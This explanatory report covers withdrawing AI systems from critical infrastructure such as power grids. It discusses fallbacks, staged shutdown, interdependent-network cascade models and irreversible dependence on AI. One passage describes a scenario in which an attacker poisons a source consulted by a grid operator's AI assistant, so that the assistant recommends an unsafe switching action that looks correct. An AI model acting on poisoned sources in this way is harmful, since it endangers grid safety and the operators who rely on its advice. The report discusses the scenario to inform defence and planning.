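# Withdrawing AI from Critical Infrastructure: Fallback Capacity, Staged Shutdown and the Limits of Reversal

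## What it means to withdraw AI from critical infrastructure

Withdrawing AI from critical infrastructure means removing an AI system from a working service, such as a power grid, a water supply or a hospital, while the service continues at a full or reduced level. Operators use AI to forecast demand, sort alarms, schedule maintenance and, in some places, control equipment directly. An operator that stops using AI, by choice or necessity, needs another way to do that work.

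A control room that runs a regional power grid might use three AI systems. The first forecasts load, the electricity that customers will draw over the coming hours. The second sorts incoming fault alarms and suggests a cause. The third gives switching advice, meaning which breakers to open and close, and in what order, when a line has to come out of service. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, covers machine learning for forecasts and for real-time advice to operators. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm tool that runs on an AI model held on the operator's own premises. Switching advice is the least established of these uses. The question is what would happen in the first hour if all three systems were switched off at two in the afternoon.

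Losing the AI forecast causes the least trouble, because the last one covers the rest of the hour and goes out of date slowly. Losing switching advice matters only when operators have to switch something. They can postpone planned work, but they have to respond right away if a line trips in a storm. Losing alarms is more serious because the effect is immediate and operators can't tell from silence alone whether the alarms are off or nothing is wrong.

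Operators in an Ohio control room faced a version of this on 14 August 2003, the day of the great north-eastern blackout, when their alarm software failed. It was ordinary software, not AI. According to the official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the last valid alarm came in at 14:14, and for over an hour nobody in the room realised that the system had stopped working. Neighbouring utilities telephoned to report trouble, but the operators discounted the reports because they were relying on outdated screens. The Task Force judged that, had the operators known of the failure, they could potentially have carried on by repeatedly scanning the displays by hand, since the rest of the control software was intact, though they would have struggled to find the screen that mattered.

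A deliberate switch-off removes the worst of that problem, since everybody in the room knows about it. Operators still have to scan the displays and keep checking whether the grid could survive its next failure. NERC's *Real-time Assessments* (2021), a presentation from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, recommends planning for the loss of the tools behind that check by setting a time limit in advance, for example 10 or 15 minutes, after which staff move to an alternate method they have drilled. Operators should therefore be using the alternate within about 15 minutes of the switch-off. If the utility has kept its older rule-based alarms running beneath the AI, the rest of the hour is familiar work with more alarms. If it has retired them, a few people have to monitor a great many displays and know where to look.

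### Infrastructure and the computers that run it

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) follows European Union usage in defining critical infrastructure as physical or virtual assets or systems essential to vital functions of society, including health, safety, security and economic well-being. EU law lists 11 sectors: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security research, notes that these sectors run continuously, mix new equipment with very old, and offer few windows for testing. These conditions make it hard to experiment, since an operator cannot, for example, close the grid for a week to practise running it without AI.

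Operational technology is the layer of computers that senses and moves physical things, such as the controllers that open valves, trip breakers and set signals. The main official guidance on AI in this layer is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. The guidance places AI on the Purdue model, a standard map of industrial networks that runs from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Models that predict from sensor data typically sit at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they work on data exported from the lower levels. Where this is still the case, removing a language model does not affect the physical process, but removing a predictive model from a local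 controller changes how a machine behaves.

AI may not stay in supporting roles for long. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Lee (2026) describes companies moving it into the control loop, with some exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for these environments, and so has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the deployments described below also suggest this shift.

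### Kinds of AI, and how much authority they hold

"AI" covers several quite different pieces of software, and they leave different holes behind.

| Kind of system | What it produces | Example from a grid | What has to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | An estimate | Tomorrow's load; a transformer likely to fail | An older statistical forecast, or judgement |
| Optimiser | The best plan under stated limits | Which plants run, and at what output | A conventional solver, or a cautious standing schedule |
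| Language-model assistant | Text in answer to a question | The procedure for isolating a line | Manuals and experienced colleagues |
| Agent | A chain of steps towards a goal, including actions | Nightly review of maintenance requests | The whole chain of work |

Many optimisers use decades-old mathematics and no machine learning, so they should not all be treated as AI. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory study by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), describes neural networks that imitate the results of a conventional power-flow solver but run much faster. A utility that removes the network can go back to the slower solver, provided somebody has maintained it. The study also reports that machine learning now often beats classical statistical models at forecasting, so a utility that goes back to those models can still forecast but loses some accuracy.

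Agents are harder to replace than optimisers, because the people who set an optimiser's problems are still there when it is removed. *A-CPES* (2026) proposes a framework for energy systems in which agents would take over the whole loop of work that people still do around the optimiser: deciding which problem it should solve in each cycle, working out why it found no solution, turning its answer into switching orders with the right sequence and interlocks, and negotiating with outside parties for spare capacity. If an agent is withdrawn after running this loop for five years, there may be nobody who has done the job recently.

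An AI's authority is separate from its type. An AI can advise, act once a person approves, or act alone. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype dispatch system for mines that has these three settings, adjustable for each agent and each class of situation. When the prototype's agents act alone, they may take only reversible actions that people have authorised in advance. An operator of such a system could begin a withdrawal by reducing the agents' authority from acting alone to acting with approval, and then to advising, before switching anything off.

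Among AI systems that act alone, Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish those that a supervisor watches and can interrupt from those in which no person takes part in routine operation. Their example of the second kind is load balancing within milliseconds, which is physically too fast for humans. No manual fallback can exist for such a system, so if its AI is withdrawn, the replacement must also be automatic. If the aim is to remove AI entirely, the replacement must be conventional automation, such as the protective relays that disconnect a faulty line by fixed rules.

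### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented case is the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Owners of plants and lines ask it for permission to take equipment out of service, and staff used to check every request by hand. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* described a trial of Genie, a generative AI platform that gave staff recommendations as they reviewed the requests. Khuhro (2026) reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that Genie was in production by 2026. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built Genie, and was reporting a talk by the grid operator's staff.

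The operator receives more than 500 requests for generators and 200 for transmission lines each day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night, Genie's agents go through 500 or more next-day requests in under eight minutes, flag anomalies, and leave a report for the morning. Another agent watches critical outages continuously and raises alerts. Human reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and formally keep the final say, but overruling Genie properly takes hours of skilled work. If the operator ever cuts the review team to match the faster process, it will no longer have enough reviewers to work without Genie, even though they will still have the right to overrule it.

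The utility Entergy Louisiana has gone further with a system that uses smart meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing. Stewart and colleagues cite reports that it has prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. They present it as a rare success in closed-loop operation, in which software controls equipment without waiting for a person. If that description is right, overriding the AI means reversing a switching action that has already happened.

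The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across a large part of the central United States, is a contrasting case. With Hitachi and Nvidia, it planned an AI tool for the studies that determine how a new power plant will affect the network. These studies take 18 to 27 months, and the tool might cut that by up to 80 per cent. Stewart and colleagues note that applicants will still be able to choose the conventional study. As long as some do, engineers will keep practising the old method, and the operator could drop the AI, though the queue would get longer.

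### Stopping, losing and withdrawing

Three events go by the name of "switching off the AI", and evidence about one often turns up as evidence about another.

A developer can stop a model by shutting down the servers or ending access. Every service that calls the model over the internet then loses it at the same moment, whatever state the service is in, but a copy running on a utility's own machines keeps running. A utility can also remove a model from its control room, but this does not affect the same model in a nearby hospital.

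A service can also lose its AI in an outage, through a crash, a cut cable or a failed update. Control room operators are familiar with such losses, at least with conventional software. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to 521 reported events between October 2013 and April 2019 that involved energy management systems, the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. A joint study by the federal energy regulator and the reliability body (FERC and NERC, 2017) looked at whether utilities could restore a collapsed grid without that software. All the participants could, some without having planned for it, but they expected the work to take longer, especially in the later stages, which need close coordination. This is encouraging only up to a point, because in an outage everyone is working to bring the tool back, and staff can postpone whatever is not urgent until it returns.

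Unlike an outage, withdrawal is deliberate and may be permanent, so staff have to do the work they could postpone if the AI were down for only an afternoon. But the operator can choose when to withdraw the AI, call in extra people and keep it running until the replacement is ready, none of which is possible in an outage.

The most obvious reason to withdraw an AI system is that it misbehaves. A model can become less accurate as conditions diverge from its training data, and CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which a service reverts to non-AI systems. A worse case is a system compromised by an attacker. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker corrupts a source that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally correct, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools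 then reuse the same bad information. At that point, someone has to trace what the assistant's advice has already affected, as well as remove the assistant.

A legal order can come from a court, a regulator or a government, and it may be directed at the supplier instead of the operator. CISA warns that suppliers based abroad may have to follow directions from their own governments that conflict with the customer's interests. Suppliers may also leave the market, and Lee asks whether operators could run manually or on legacy systems if a market correction made an AI application unavailable overnight. An operator given a year's notice can plan the withdrawal, but if the supplier disappears overnight, the operator faces an outage of unknown length.

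The reason for withdrawal also determines whether another AI system is an adequate replacement. Such a substitution ends dependence on the original supplier but leaves dependence on AI unchanged. That may be enough if the vendor has gone bankrupt. It is a poor response if the system has been compromised, because different products can share the same model weights, software libraries or cloud provider. Thapa and colleagues point out that a fault in these shared parts can affect organisations that look independent of each other.

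### Infrastructure needs AI, and AI needs infrastructure

AI and critical infrastructure depend on each other, a relation engineers call interdependence. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) observe in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that AI is becoming essential to managing energy, transport and communications, while AI itself needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications.

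Any plan for restoring the grid after a blackout has to work without AI at the start, whatever the operator's views on withdrawal. An assistant hosted in a distant data centre needs electricity and cooling there, as well as a working connection to the control room. Running the model on site removes the need for that connection, but the model still needs power.

A utility that withdrew its AI forecaster today would face a harder problem than the one its staff solved by hand twenty years ago, and its current staff may be out of practice. Stewart and colleagues explain that a data centre's demand follows its users and computing jobs, not the weather or the time of day, which forecasters have traditionally relied on. AI is thus making the grid harder to predict by the old methods while supplying new methods that can handle the change. If many services dropped AI together, the data centres' demand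 would also shift, and the grid would have to absorb that too.

### What a credible withdrawal needs

A credible withdrawal requires the authority and means to switch the system off, a working fallback, a safe order of steps, and enough time.

AI in critical infrastructure can be hard to find and switch off. Some of it comes inside equipment that a utility bought for other reasons, so CISA advises buyers to specify in the contract when AI features can be disabled and to give the operator control over them. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", the unapproved use of AI tools by staff for tasks such as troubleshooting or writing code. This use appears on no inventory, and a shutdown order will not reach it. It must also be clear who has the authority to switch AI off. If a shift supervisor has to wait for a vendor or a board to agree, the ability to disable a system is of little use when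 a problem arises overnight.

The fallback is the people, equipment and procedures that carry the service when the AI is absent, though it need not deliver the full service. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), from a forum of North American transmission companies, takes a "spare tire" approach to losing control software and identifies 11 key capabilities that operators would need to keep working. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes a descending series of fallbacks for a grid, from running plants more conservatively, through automatic protection, to cutting off some customers in a controlled way. Organisations tend to leave labour out of their budgets for a fallback. Stewart and colleagues cite a chatbot at the British supplier Octopus Energy that handles 44 per cent of customer enquiries, equivalent to the work of 250 people. To withdraw it, the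 company would need to find those people or leave enquiries unanswered.

A fallback must also be free of the fault that made it necessary. When the main server failed in Ohio in 2003, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. An AI-independent fallback, which uses no AI at any step, is therefore worth distinguishing from a second or weaker model on standby, which could share the first model's fault.

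Staged withdrawal means removing systems in a planned order, with a check after each step and a way to pause or go back. The order matters because other tools may depend on the AI's output, and CISA tells operators to list those components as well as the AI itself. In the control room described above, a sensible plan might remove the switching advice first, since a person already gives the orders. The old forecast could then run beside the new one for some days before the changeover, and the alarms could stay until extra staff are watching the screens. If the alarm system were compromised, it would have to go first. The checks need as much care as the removals. At 15:08 on the day of the blackout, technicians in Ohio restarted the server, saw every process running and believed they had fixed it. They did not check with the operators, who were receiving no alarms.

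Handover time runs from the decision to withdraw the AI until the fallback delivers the minimum acceptable service. Suppose it is 40 minutes, and the service can run for 15 minutes without AI before it falls below that minimum. If the operator no longer wants the AI but can safely keep using it, the AI can stay on while staff prepare the fallback, and customers notice nothing. If the AI is compromised and must be shut off immediately, the service spends 25 minutes below the minimum. Whether that is tolerable depends on the impact tolerance, which is the longest or most severe disruption that the operator or its regulator has declared acceptable.

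Withdrawal can also become harder over the longer term. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they would need when it fails, and Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. A service may eventually cross an irreversibility threshold, which nobody has measured, and be unable to return to working without AI in any useful time or at any acceptable cost.

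Nobody has tested withdrawal directly by removing every AI system from a large working service and observing what happens, so the available evidence is indirect. Network theory uses simplified models, and grid restoration practice and engineering design developed around older machines. Experiments on people usually take away one aid from one person. Outages are accidents that end when the system comes back, and the ordered removals of 2026 left other AI systems available. Surveys and legal texts record what organisations report or must promise, which can differ from what they could do in practice.

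## Network theory: how failures spread between connected systems

A failure in one service can bring down another, and how it spreads depends on how the two are connected. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) describes four types of interdependence. Physical interdependence is an exchange of materials, as when a power station needs cooling water and a waterworks needs electricity for its pumps. Cyber interdependence is a reliance on information, such as the commands a substation receives from a control centre. Geographic interdependence requires only that two systems be close enough for one flood to reach both. Logical interdependence covers all other links, such as those created by money, law or human decisions.

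A single AI system can create physical, cyber, geographic and logical links between infrastructure systems. A utility that sends its data to a hosted model depends on a data centre for information, and the data centre depends on the grid for electricity. The utility and the data centre may also be on the same flood plain. A court order against the model's supplier would affect every utility that uses the model, even if no wire connects them. Logical links like this are easy to overlook because most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links, according to a 2016 paper from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security.

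Failures already spread in both directions between power grids and computer systems. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, their data centres kept running on backup power. Even so, traffic at four major exchange points, where internet networks meet, fell by 33 to 70 per cent, and the disruption reached networks in Morocco and Angola. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how Europe's internet depends on its substations, notes that Spain's grid took 16 hours to recover, while the industry standard requires a data centre to store only 12 hours of fuel. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand to disappear suddenly. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that the loss was spread over 25 to 30 substations. Such a sudden drop in demand disturbs the grid in turn, because supply and demand must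 stay in balance from second to second.

Neither event ran away. Network theorists have tried to work out when one would.

### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents the best-known model. It has two networks, A and B, whose nodes are linked at random. The nodes in A could be power stations and those in B the computers that control them. Every node in A has one partner in B, and neither partner works without the other. A node also stops working if it is cut off from its own network's main cluster, the one large group in which every node can reach every other.

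Suppose each node has four links on average, and the cascade starts when a random 40 per cent of A's nodes fail. Some of the remaining 60 per cent lose their route to the main cluster, so only 53 per cent of A's nodes still work. The failed nodes' partners in B then fail. B is wired differently, so its losses strand a different set of nodes, and the working share drops to 43 per cent. The stranded nodes' partners in A fail next, and the following few rounds leave 39, 36 and 34 per cent working. Losses then slow to about one and a half percentage points a round, which could be mistaken for the end of the cascade, before speeding up again. After about fifteen rounds, nothing works in either network.

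If the initial loss had been 38 per cent rather than 40, the cascade would have stopped with about 37 per cent of nodes still working instead of none.

The reason lies in a short equation. Let p be the share of nodes left after the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end. A node works at the end only if it meets three conditions:

- It escaped the initial failure, which has probability p.
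- It has at least one link to a working node in its own network. In a large random network, the number of such links follows a Poisson distribution with mean kP, so the chance of having none is e^(−kP) and the chance of having at least one is 1 − e^(−kP).
- Its partner has at least one link to a working node in the other network. The two networks are wired independently, so this has the same probability, 1 − e^(−kP), again.

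Multiplying the three gives:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

For a single network there is no partner, and the square disappears:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

Both equations have the solution P = 0, in which nothing works, so part of a network can keep working only if its equation has another solution. In the single network, the right-hand side is close to pkP when P is small, so a second solution exists as long as pk is greater than 1. As p falls towards 1/k, that solution shrinks smoothly to zero, so the network fails gradually.

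In the coupled pair, the right-hand side is close to pk²P² when P is small, which is much less than P itself. A small main cluster therefore cannot sustain itself, and the pair has either a large one or none. To find the point of collapse, write x for kP and rearrange the equation as:

pk = x / (1 − e^(−x))²

The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at x = 1.2564. So if p falls below 2.4554/k, the only solution is zero. Just before p falls below that threshold, the working share is still 1.2564/k.

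With k = 4, a single network fragments at p = 0.25, after losing 75 per cent of its nodes, and by then its main cluster has already shrunk to almost nothing. The coupled pair collapses at p = 0.614, after losing about 39 per cent. Just before the collapse, 31 per cent of its nodes are still working, and one more small loss makes them all fail. A single network that had lost the same 39 per cent would still have about 54 per cent of its nodes in the main cluster.

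A single network with a few very well-connected hubs withstands random failures well, because they seldom hit a hub. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that in the coupled model, such networks are more fragile than evenly connected ones with the same average number of links. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and if that node is disconnected early, the hub fails too.

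The mathematics describes at least one real system. *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, reports a laboratory version made from two layers of superconducting material with an insulator between them. When a grain in one layer stops superconducting, it gives off heat, which can stop grains in the other layer, and the pair shows the abrupt change that the theory predicts. Infrastructure is a much harder test, because the model leaves out operators, repairs, backup batteries and the passage of time, and assumes that every node fails the instant its partner does.

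### Partial coupling and self-sufficient nodes

Real power stations don't all depend on the internet. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, relaxed the assumption of full dependence by letting only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other. The rest can work without the other network but still need a connection to their own network's main cluster.

If enough nodes are self-sufficient, failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but the working share shrinks gradually towards zero instead of collapsing abruptly. When all of B depends on A, and the two networks have the same average number of links per node, an abrupt collapse becomes possible once more than about 21 per cent of A depends on B. AI and the grid resemble this case, because every data centre ultimately needs electricity but only some of the grid needs a data centre.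 The threshold is higher when the dependence is equal in both directions. A formula in Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016), *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, gives 50 per cent for networks with four links per node.

Yuan and colleagues also studied protecting networks with "reinforced" nodes, which can keep a small cluster running after it loses contact with the main one, as a neighbourhood's own generators might. They found that reinforcing at most 17.56 per cent of the nodes in each network, chosen at random, is enough to prevent abrupt collapse in two fully coupled random networks, whatever their average number of links. The same calculation for three networks gives about 35 per cent. When they coupled a map of the US power grid to an artificial network with hubs, and made 65 per cent of nodes dependent, reinforcing about 2 per cent was enough.

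These figures would make poor targets for most utilities, which face a different problem. A reinforced node in this model can survive isolation from the rest of its own network, but it still fails if its partner in the other network fails. A utility that can run its control room without AI has the self-sufficiency that Parshani and colleagues modelled, and considerably more of this protection is needed. In their lopsided case, about 79 per cent of A's nodes would have to be self-sufficient to rule out an abrupt collapse.

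Even that figure is doubtful for real infrastructure, because random networks let any node link to any other, whereas power lines and water pipes mostly join places that are near each other. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) repeated the analysis on square lattices, in which each node links only to its neighbours. On these lattices, any coupling at all made the collapse abrupt. A single lattice breaks apart after losing about 41 per cent of its nodes, while two fully coupled lattices collapse when each has lost about 17 per cent. The theory therefore gives no general figure for the share of operators who need a fallback to prevent a sudden collapse. Depending on the layout, it could be half or nearly all of them.

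### What happens when the models include physics

Engineers have objected to this approach. In the models above, failure spreads along links or to a partner. When a line in a grid fails, its current spreads over every parallel path, in proportions fixed by the laws of electricity, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. A map of which nodes are connected is not enough to predict where the current will go or which line will overload next.

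Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared measures based only on a map of the grid's connections with the size of the blackout in a simulation of power flows. They used 40 control areas from the eastern North American grid, with more than 29,000 nodes in total, and a standard test network. They removed up to ten nodes at a time, either at random or in a deliberate order.

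The measures moved in the same direction on average but often differed for individual failures. One map-based measure, the share of generators that a node can no longer reach, had a correlation of 0.477 with blackout size across all the simulations, but only 0.210 when the failures were random. Many disturbances that cut off less than a tenth of the connections to generators caused very large blackouts. The measures also differed on which attacks were the most dangerous. In the power-flow simulation, removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72 per cent of demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 5 per cent for the ten that carried the least.

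This shows that one can infer little about a blackout from the percentage of failed nodes, the quantity on which the Buldyrev result depends, without also knowing which nodes failed. Hines and colleagues did not study coupling, so their work doesn't show that the coupled model is wrong about it.

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found that some coupling between networks reduces the risk of large cascades. They used a sandpile model, in which a node that exceeds its load limit sheds its load onto its neighbours, which may then overflow in turn. Links to a second network let the first shed some of its excess load there. As the share of nodes with such a link rose from 0.1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of one network fell by 70 per cent. Beyond that, the chance rose again,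 because the second network could send its own overloads across and because each new link added capacity, and so more load, to the system.

The largest cascades across both networks together kept growing as links were added, even up to the best level, so adding links could make each network safer but the combined system more dangerous. The best level also differs between unequal networks. In one simulation, the network with less capacity did best with links on about 5 per cent of its nodes, and the larger one with links on about 30 per cent.

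The sandpile model does not follow the laws of electricity either, as Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge. A more basic problem with applying it to AI is that the benefit in the model comes from a neighbour that absorbs load, and an AI supplier cannot absorb a grid's surplus power. Their 7.5 per cent therefore does not indicate how much AI a grid should use. The conflict between an operator's interest and the system's may well apply to AI too, since a utility that adopts the same AI as everybody else may gain from it while adding to a shared risk, but this is an analogy that the model does not establish.

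The most direct challenge comes from Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. They coupled a model of the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes, to a communication network of nearly the same shape. Once every simulated minute, a control centre used the network to collect measurements, then computed the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines. The communication network thus had a job to do, which it lacks in the Buldyrev model. They simulated it in three versions:

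| Version | When a grid node loses power | When a communication node fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communications keep running on batteries | Operators can't see or control that grid node | Grid becomes more robust |
| Intermediate | Communications may fail, and the chance grows with the local loss of power | Operators can't see or control that grid node | Grid becomes more robust, though less so than in the ideal version |
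| Vulnerable | Communications may fail | Generators and demand at that grid node fail at once | Grid becomes less robust |

For each version, Korkali and colleagues repeatedly knocked out a random 5 per cent of the nodes and recorded how much of the demand the grid could still serve. Full coupling worked best in the ideal and intermediate versions, whereas no coupling worked best when they ran the Buldyrev model on the same grid. Only the vulnerable version agreed with the Buldyrev model, and they regard that version as unrealistic because industry standards aim to prevent that kind of link. An earlier version of the study, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues' *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), found that even in the vulnerable version, coupling only slightly reduced the average share of demand served.

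Korkali and colleagues also dispute a common reading among theorists of the Italian blackout of September 2003 as a cascade between coupled networks. Communication failures reportedly made the blackout longer by hampering the effort to restore power, whereas in the coupled models such failures spread a blackout over a wider area.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that coupling is dangerous when a node fails as soon as it loses its partner, but they disagree about whether infrastructure works this way. The engineers have the better case for the communication networks of an ordinary grid, because substations keep running when they lose contact with the control centre. However, the engineers' results also come from simulations, and Korkali and colleagues say that no single model captures every way a blackout spreads.

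### One AI model in many control rooms

None of the studies above includes an AI system. To apply them to withdrawal, the obvious choice is to treat the AI as a node on which many others depend. If fifty utilities use the same model from the same supplier, removing it affects all fifty at once.

Basic probability shows why that matters. Suppose that 100 utilities use AI from 100 different suppliers, and that each supplier independently has a one in ten chance of having to withdraw its product in a given year. On average, ten utilities lose their AI each year, and the chance that 39 or more lose it in the same year is less than one in a trillion. Now suppose that all 100 use one supplier with the same one in ten chance. The average is still ten a year, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 lose their AI together. Sharing a supplier therefore makes a very large loss far more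 likely without changing the average. This is the best-supported inference in the subject, and it requires no assumptions about cascades.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, distinguishes common-mode failure, in which one weakness makes several services fail under similar conditions, from propagation, in which one service's failure contributes to another's. Because a shared weakness can take down many services without a cascade, their failing together is not evidence that any of them brought down the rest. In a withdrawal, a common-mode loss calls for a fallback at every site, while propagation can sometimes be stopped by protecting the links between sites.

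Thapa and colleagues argue that AI can produce both, since shared models and synchronised automation let failures spread by routes that a map of physical connections will not show. Sharma and Pursiainen say an AI failure could spread far beyond its origin because so many other services depend on electricity and communications. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by a model or a measurement.

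The closest formal treatment of a shared supplier is *Optimal redundancy against disjoint vulnerabilities in networks* (2015), which gives every node a colour and lets all nodes of one colour fail together. The colour can stand for anything the nodes have in common, such as a software version or an owner. Two nodes are securely connected if, whichever colour fails, some path between them avoids it. A pair can have many paths between them and still fail this test if all the paths pass through the same colour. *Color-avoiding percolation* (2016) adds that requiring connections to avoid more colours makes them more resistant to shared failures, but may reduce the number of nodes that can be connected.

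In these terms, a backup protects against withdrawal only if it has a different colour from the system it replaces. Two AI products that run on the same underlying model have the same colour, even if different companies sell them. Different models may also share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running on 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of the same program. A substantial number of the versions had failures in common. An older experiment by Knight and Leveson found the same with human programmers, who tend to make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

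That evidence comes from software, and nobody has repeated the experiment with grid forecasts or alarm tools. The evidence is still a reason not to treat a second model as an independent backup when the first has been withdrawn for a fault.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper about shared algorithms in areas such as hiring and lending, finds some considerations in favour of using one algorithm. It cautions against settling the matter by analogy with farming, where a single crop variety can fail all at once. In infrastructure, a widely used model might receive more testing than any one utility could afford. That would lower the chance of having to withdraw the model, but not the number of sites affected if it were withdrawn.

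### From losing the AI to losing the service

The models differ on what happens after the removal. Applying the Buldyrev thresholds to AI requires assuming that a control room stops working when its AI does, which would sometimes be true. The vulnerable version of Korkali's grid is a fairly good model for an AI that balances load within milliseconds and has no conventional automation as backup. It is a poor model for an AI that forecasts load, because the grid keeps running on the last forecast while staff prepare another.

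An example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a power grid and a communication network fully depend on each other, with four links per node, and 60 per cent of the grid's nodes use the same AI. If a quarter of those nodes have a working fallback, withdrawing the AI disables 45 per cent of the grid. That exceeds the 39 per cent threshold, so both networks collapse. If half have a fallback, which requires fallbacks at another 15 per cent of the grid's nodes, withdrawal disables 30 per cent of the grid and the cascade stops with about 56 per cent of nodes working. But if the AI only gives advice, and every site can run for an hour without it, withdrawal disables no nodes at the start and there is no cascade.

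The direction of this result holds in all the models, because sites that can run without the AI don't fail when it is withdrawn and can't pass the failure on. The percentages are only illustrations, because the calculation relies on the doubtful assumption about partners and treats the AI's users as a random sample of the grid, which they probably aren't. Large utilities may adopt a product first, or neighbours may buy it together. Simulations by Hines and colleagues suggest that which sites use the AI could matter more than how many do, since ten busy nodes caused a blackout fourteen times as large as ten quiet ones. A regulator with limited money for fallbacks would do better to start with the busiest sites than to aim for a fixed share of all sites.

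Korkali's results suggest a different drawback of withdrawal. If an AI system helps operators stop overloads from spreading, removing it leaves a grid that still works but, like the uncoupled one in the simulations, is less able to survive the next disturbance. An operator who can choose the date should therefore withdraw such a system when storms are unlikely and demand is low. The control centre in the simulation used conventional optimisation and no AI, so a utility might recover much of the benefit by keeping a conventional solver in working order. The simulation cannot show how much AI adds beyond that.

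In the Buldyrev model, removing nodes in stages does not by itself reduce the final damage. Removing 20 per cent of the nodes and later another 20 per cent has the same final result as removing all 40 per cent at once, because failed nodes never recover. Staged withdrawal helps if more sites are made self-sufficient between steps, so that later steps disable fewer of them. If the fallbacks stay as they were, staging only delays the loss, though in a real grid, unlike the model, even a delay can give staff time to act.

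Newer models can represent some of what the older ones leave out. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency*, treat a data centre as a plant that turns electrical power into computing power for other infrastructure. In their case study, adjusting the data centre's share of electricity as conditions changed improved the system's resilience by more than 20 per cent during a power shortage. Of the recent models, this is the closest to a grid with an AI layer, but it deals with a shortage of computing power, and a utility that deliberately withdraws an AI system may have computing power to spare.

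For withdrawal, a more useful tool may be the model in *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026), in which each component can be failed, degraded or fully working. The model also allows alternatives, so a component can depend on either of two things. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) uses the same model, on the grounds that a map of connections alone can mislead. Both studies apply it to outages in power and communication networks, and neither includes AI. But a researcher could use it to describe a control room that needs either its AI or enough trained staff, and that runs in a degraded state on staff alone. Evidence from outside network theory would be needed to establish whether the staff could run it, and for how long. The cascade models end when failures stop spreading,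 so they cannot show whether a collapsed grid could restart or whether faded skills could return.

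## Models of dependence that cannot be undone

A utility can lose the ability to run without AI even as its forecasts improve and its customers see fewer outages every year. Experienced operators retire, old control panels go unrepaired, and new staff never learn to work unaided. Performance figures don't reflect these losses because the AI now does the work that those people and panels used to do, so the utility discovers them only when somebody tries to switch the AI off.

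Better AI can speed up dependence on AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose workers back up an AI system, and shows that a more reliable AI reduces both the need for human skill and the chances to practise it.

### Older theories of decisions that are hard to reverse

In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the dilemma of control. Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, "control has become costly and slow". In 1908, for example, it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

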